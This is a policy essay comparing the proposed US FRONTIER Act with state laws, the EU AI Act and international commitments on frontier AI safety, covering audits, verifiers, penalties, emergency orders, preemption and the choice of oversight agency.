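The bill handles incidents better than California's law because it counts any "loss of control" as an incident, not only one that causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. After that attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment to the bill, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

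The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for that framework. The Accord has no such requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Accenture runs a business group with Anthropic, so whether this rule would bar it from auditing Anthropic depends on what counts as a financial interest.

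Licensed verifiers have a harder job than auditors. They must judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If B is the benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H its cost, a simple version of the test is

B > pH

A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a possible catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion passes if p is below 2%. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities precisely enough for a verifier to distinguish 1%, which would pass, from 4%, which would fail. The formula also allows more danger as a model becomes more profitable, even though the people exposed to it may not be the ones who benefit.

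The bill uses this broad criterion partly to avoid fixing a test in law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods while the government removes the licences of those whose work fails. This is a good answer to the problem of obsolete tests but a weaker one to the missing pass mark, because the developer chooses its verifier, and a verifier that tends to estimate 1% will probably have more clients than one that estimates 4%. The Under Secretary could limit this by setting common minimum requirements for assessments.

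### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that broke the transparency or verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. Over a year, that could reach $365 million per violation, enough to matter to a very large company. Failing to register would cost only $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of the spending threshold for a "large" developer.

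The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

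Under the bill, Anthropic would have received written reasons for the Fable 5 directive and the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the government could still cite other grounds, such as export control, so Anthropic might have been treated the same way.

Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier, while a company still has time to fix a gap in its safeguards. This seems right, because the bill lets the government fine a company for missing paperwork or stop it when a catastrophe is imminent, but gives the government few ways to respond when a verifier reports that the safeguards are merely inadequate.

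### Congress after the midterms

Several other proposals compete with the FRONTIER Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Benedetto and Lewis (2026) explain in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* that another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The two Sanders and Casar bills to ban superintelligence are in committee, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

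In June, OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI. The FRONTIER Act would not introduce this, because it relies on private verifiers. A large developer has sensible reasons to want a government test. It can afford one, and if it has to satisfy officials anyway, it may prefer a known procedure to a phone call from them. OpenAI's proposal still deserves some weight because the company would have to take the test itself.

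The November elections changed who will write the next version. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats need four Republicans to pass them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

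Trahan is nevertheless rewriting the bill in a way that may lose her the support of its main Republican sponsor. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

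Congress might agree more easily on a smaller bill. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits.

### What the states already require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already turn some voluntary promises into obligations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own rules also breaks the law. This is a clever way to regulate a field without agreed tests, but it rewards vague frameworks. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop a release at a stated test score.

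Both laws put their main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California also requires these developers to send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. From 1 January 2027, New York will charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

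These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in under half an hour. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

Neither law requires an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 requires one every year from 2028. The first audits will come more than a year after the Accord's signatories are due to hire their own auditors, but the Illinois requirement will still apply if the companies lose interest.

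Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed oversight of AI verifiers and auditors. SB 813 proposed private verification bodies under state supervision, and its original version gave developers certified by these bodies a defence against some injury claims. That defence would strongly encourage developers to seek certification, but it would leave victims worse off if the verifier had been careless. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct. Nobody supervises auditors under the Accord, so a public register would be an inexpensive first step.

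### Duties with fines in Europe

The European Union has gone furthest in connecting a voluntary code to a legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 does. In most cases, the Code calls for independent outside evaluators to examine the riskiest models.

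Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act, while other developers must show compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act. Congress could copy this arrangement by writing a short list of duties and making NIST's testing guidance one accepted way of meeting them.

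Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers.

| Law | Outside check | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
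| EU AI Act | Commission can evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation, though regulators often impose much less than the maximum. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

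Europe can enforce these duties against American companies because the companies want to sell there. It has less influence over a model that a company uses only internally in California, and some of the worst risks may arise from such internal use.

International promises are much weaker. On 9 November 2026, France announced a joint text on AI security, signed by developers including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The US government did not sign. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, so a US signature would have had more diplomatic than practical value.

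### Who may override the states

The Trump administration has tried for a year to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* (Farmer, 2026) explains that state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

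Political pressure has worked better than legal argument. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress could settle the question, but its approach has changed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the "floor" of state law into a "federal ceiling".

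The July bill is narrower in subject. It bars states only from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. But the July summary mentions no three-year limit, so the override could last much longer. The word "new" is also confusing, because SB 53 was already in force, yet the summary lists it among the laws the clause targets.

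On 19 November Trahan proposed reversing the approach, so that the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Obernolte had hoped in September for a House vote in December. At the start of December, Congress had still passed no law overriding the states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a conference panel on the subject on 1 December, where Fiefia complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith attributes the three-year term to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft.

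### One rule or several

The case for a single federal rule is that a company can't sensibly build a different model for each state. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said on the December panel that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and might drive some of them out of the stricter states. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

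This argument applies much better to AI law in general than to frontier safety. Most of CCIA's $600 billion figure is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The main duties in California and New York fall on large companies, which can afford lawyers to review three statutes and could follow the strictest rule everywhere.

Supporters of a federal rule reply that if the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, Californian legislators govern developers in Texas, whose voters can't remove them. They also argue that catastrophic risks cross state borders, and that a national agency can hire experts and read classified intelligence that a state office can't. Fiefia himself thinks catastrophic risk is a federal matter, and wants the states to keep authority over subjects such as fraud and children's safety.

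Even so, a weak federal law that overrides the states would be worse than none. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to find the best state protections and match them nationally, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts. A federal minimum would let states react when federal law falls behind, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only after a death, while federal law might allow 72 hours but also cover harmless losses of control. A court could reasonably consider either law more protective.

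Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework. If the override began when the president signed the bill, some state duties could disappear before federal ones replaced them. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent applied.

### Whether to require a licence

A licensing law would bar companies from releasing, or perhaps from training, a model without the government's permission. The June order rules out such licensing under its own section, but Congress could still require it.

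Car designs don't need individual licences because manufacturers can recall the cars. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, and nobody can recall a pathogen. Checking a model after release is not enough when a mistake can't be reversed. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the model, while an emergency order puts it on officials, who may learn of the danger late.

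Opponents reply that a licensing office would have no good test to apply, so its officials would have to rely on judgement. They would get more blame for approving one disastrous model than for delaying ten useful ones. Large companies could wait and hire lawyers, but small ones might not survive the delay. This is a serious objection to licensing every new model, because most new models are probably safe enough.

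But a statute could at least supply the deadlines, written reasons and appeals that the government's informal licensing in June lacked. It could also require licences only for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model whose developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. For everything else, the FRONTIER Act's approach of licensing verifiers rather than models is less burdensome, provided the government can act on a bad report.

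### A civilian or a security agency

The choice of agency affects what a standard will measure. The NSA understands hacking better than any civilian body, its staff already have security clearances, and it can protect a secret test from foreign spies. These are good reasons to let it measure a model's ability to attack computers.

These are weaker reasons to let the NSA decide whether a company may release a model. The NSA also uses software flaws to spy on foreign governments, so it may have reasons unrelated to public safety for wanting a model that finds them. It has less to offer on biology. Its secrecy would make it hard for a company to challenge a mistake, and foreign customers might wonder what else the NSA had done with a model before they got it.

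CAISI has no such conflict, and other parts of NIST have long published test methods. But CAISI depends on agreements with developers and on the goodwill of the Commerce Secretary. The June draft would have given it a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, and the draft left CAISI's standards voluntary.

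A civilian agency can also act abruptly, as the Commerce Department did when it issued the Fable 5 directive. The main protections for companies and the public are procedural: published criteria, written reasons and a court that can review them. A sensible division of labor would let the NSA run the classified cyber tests and report the results to a civilian regulator, which would make the decision and defend it in public.
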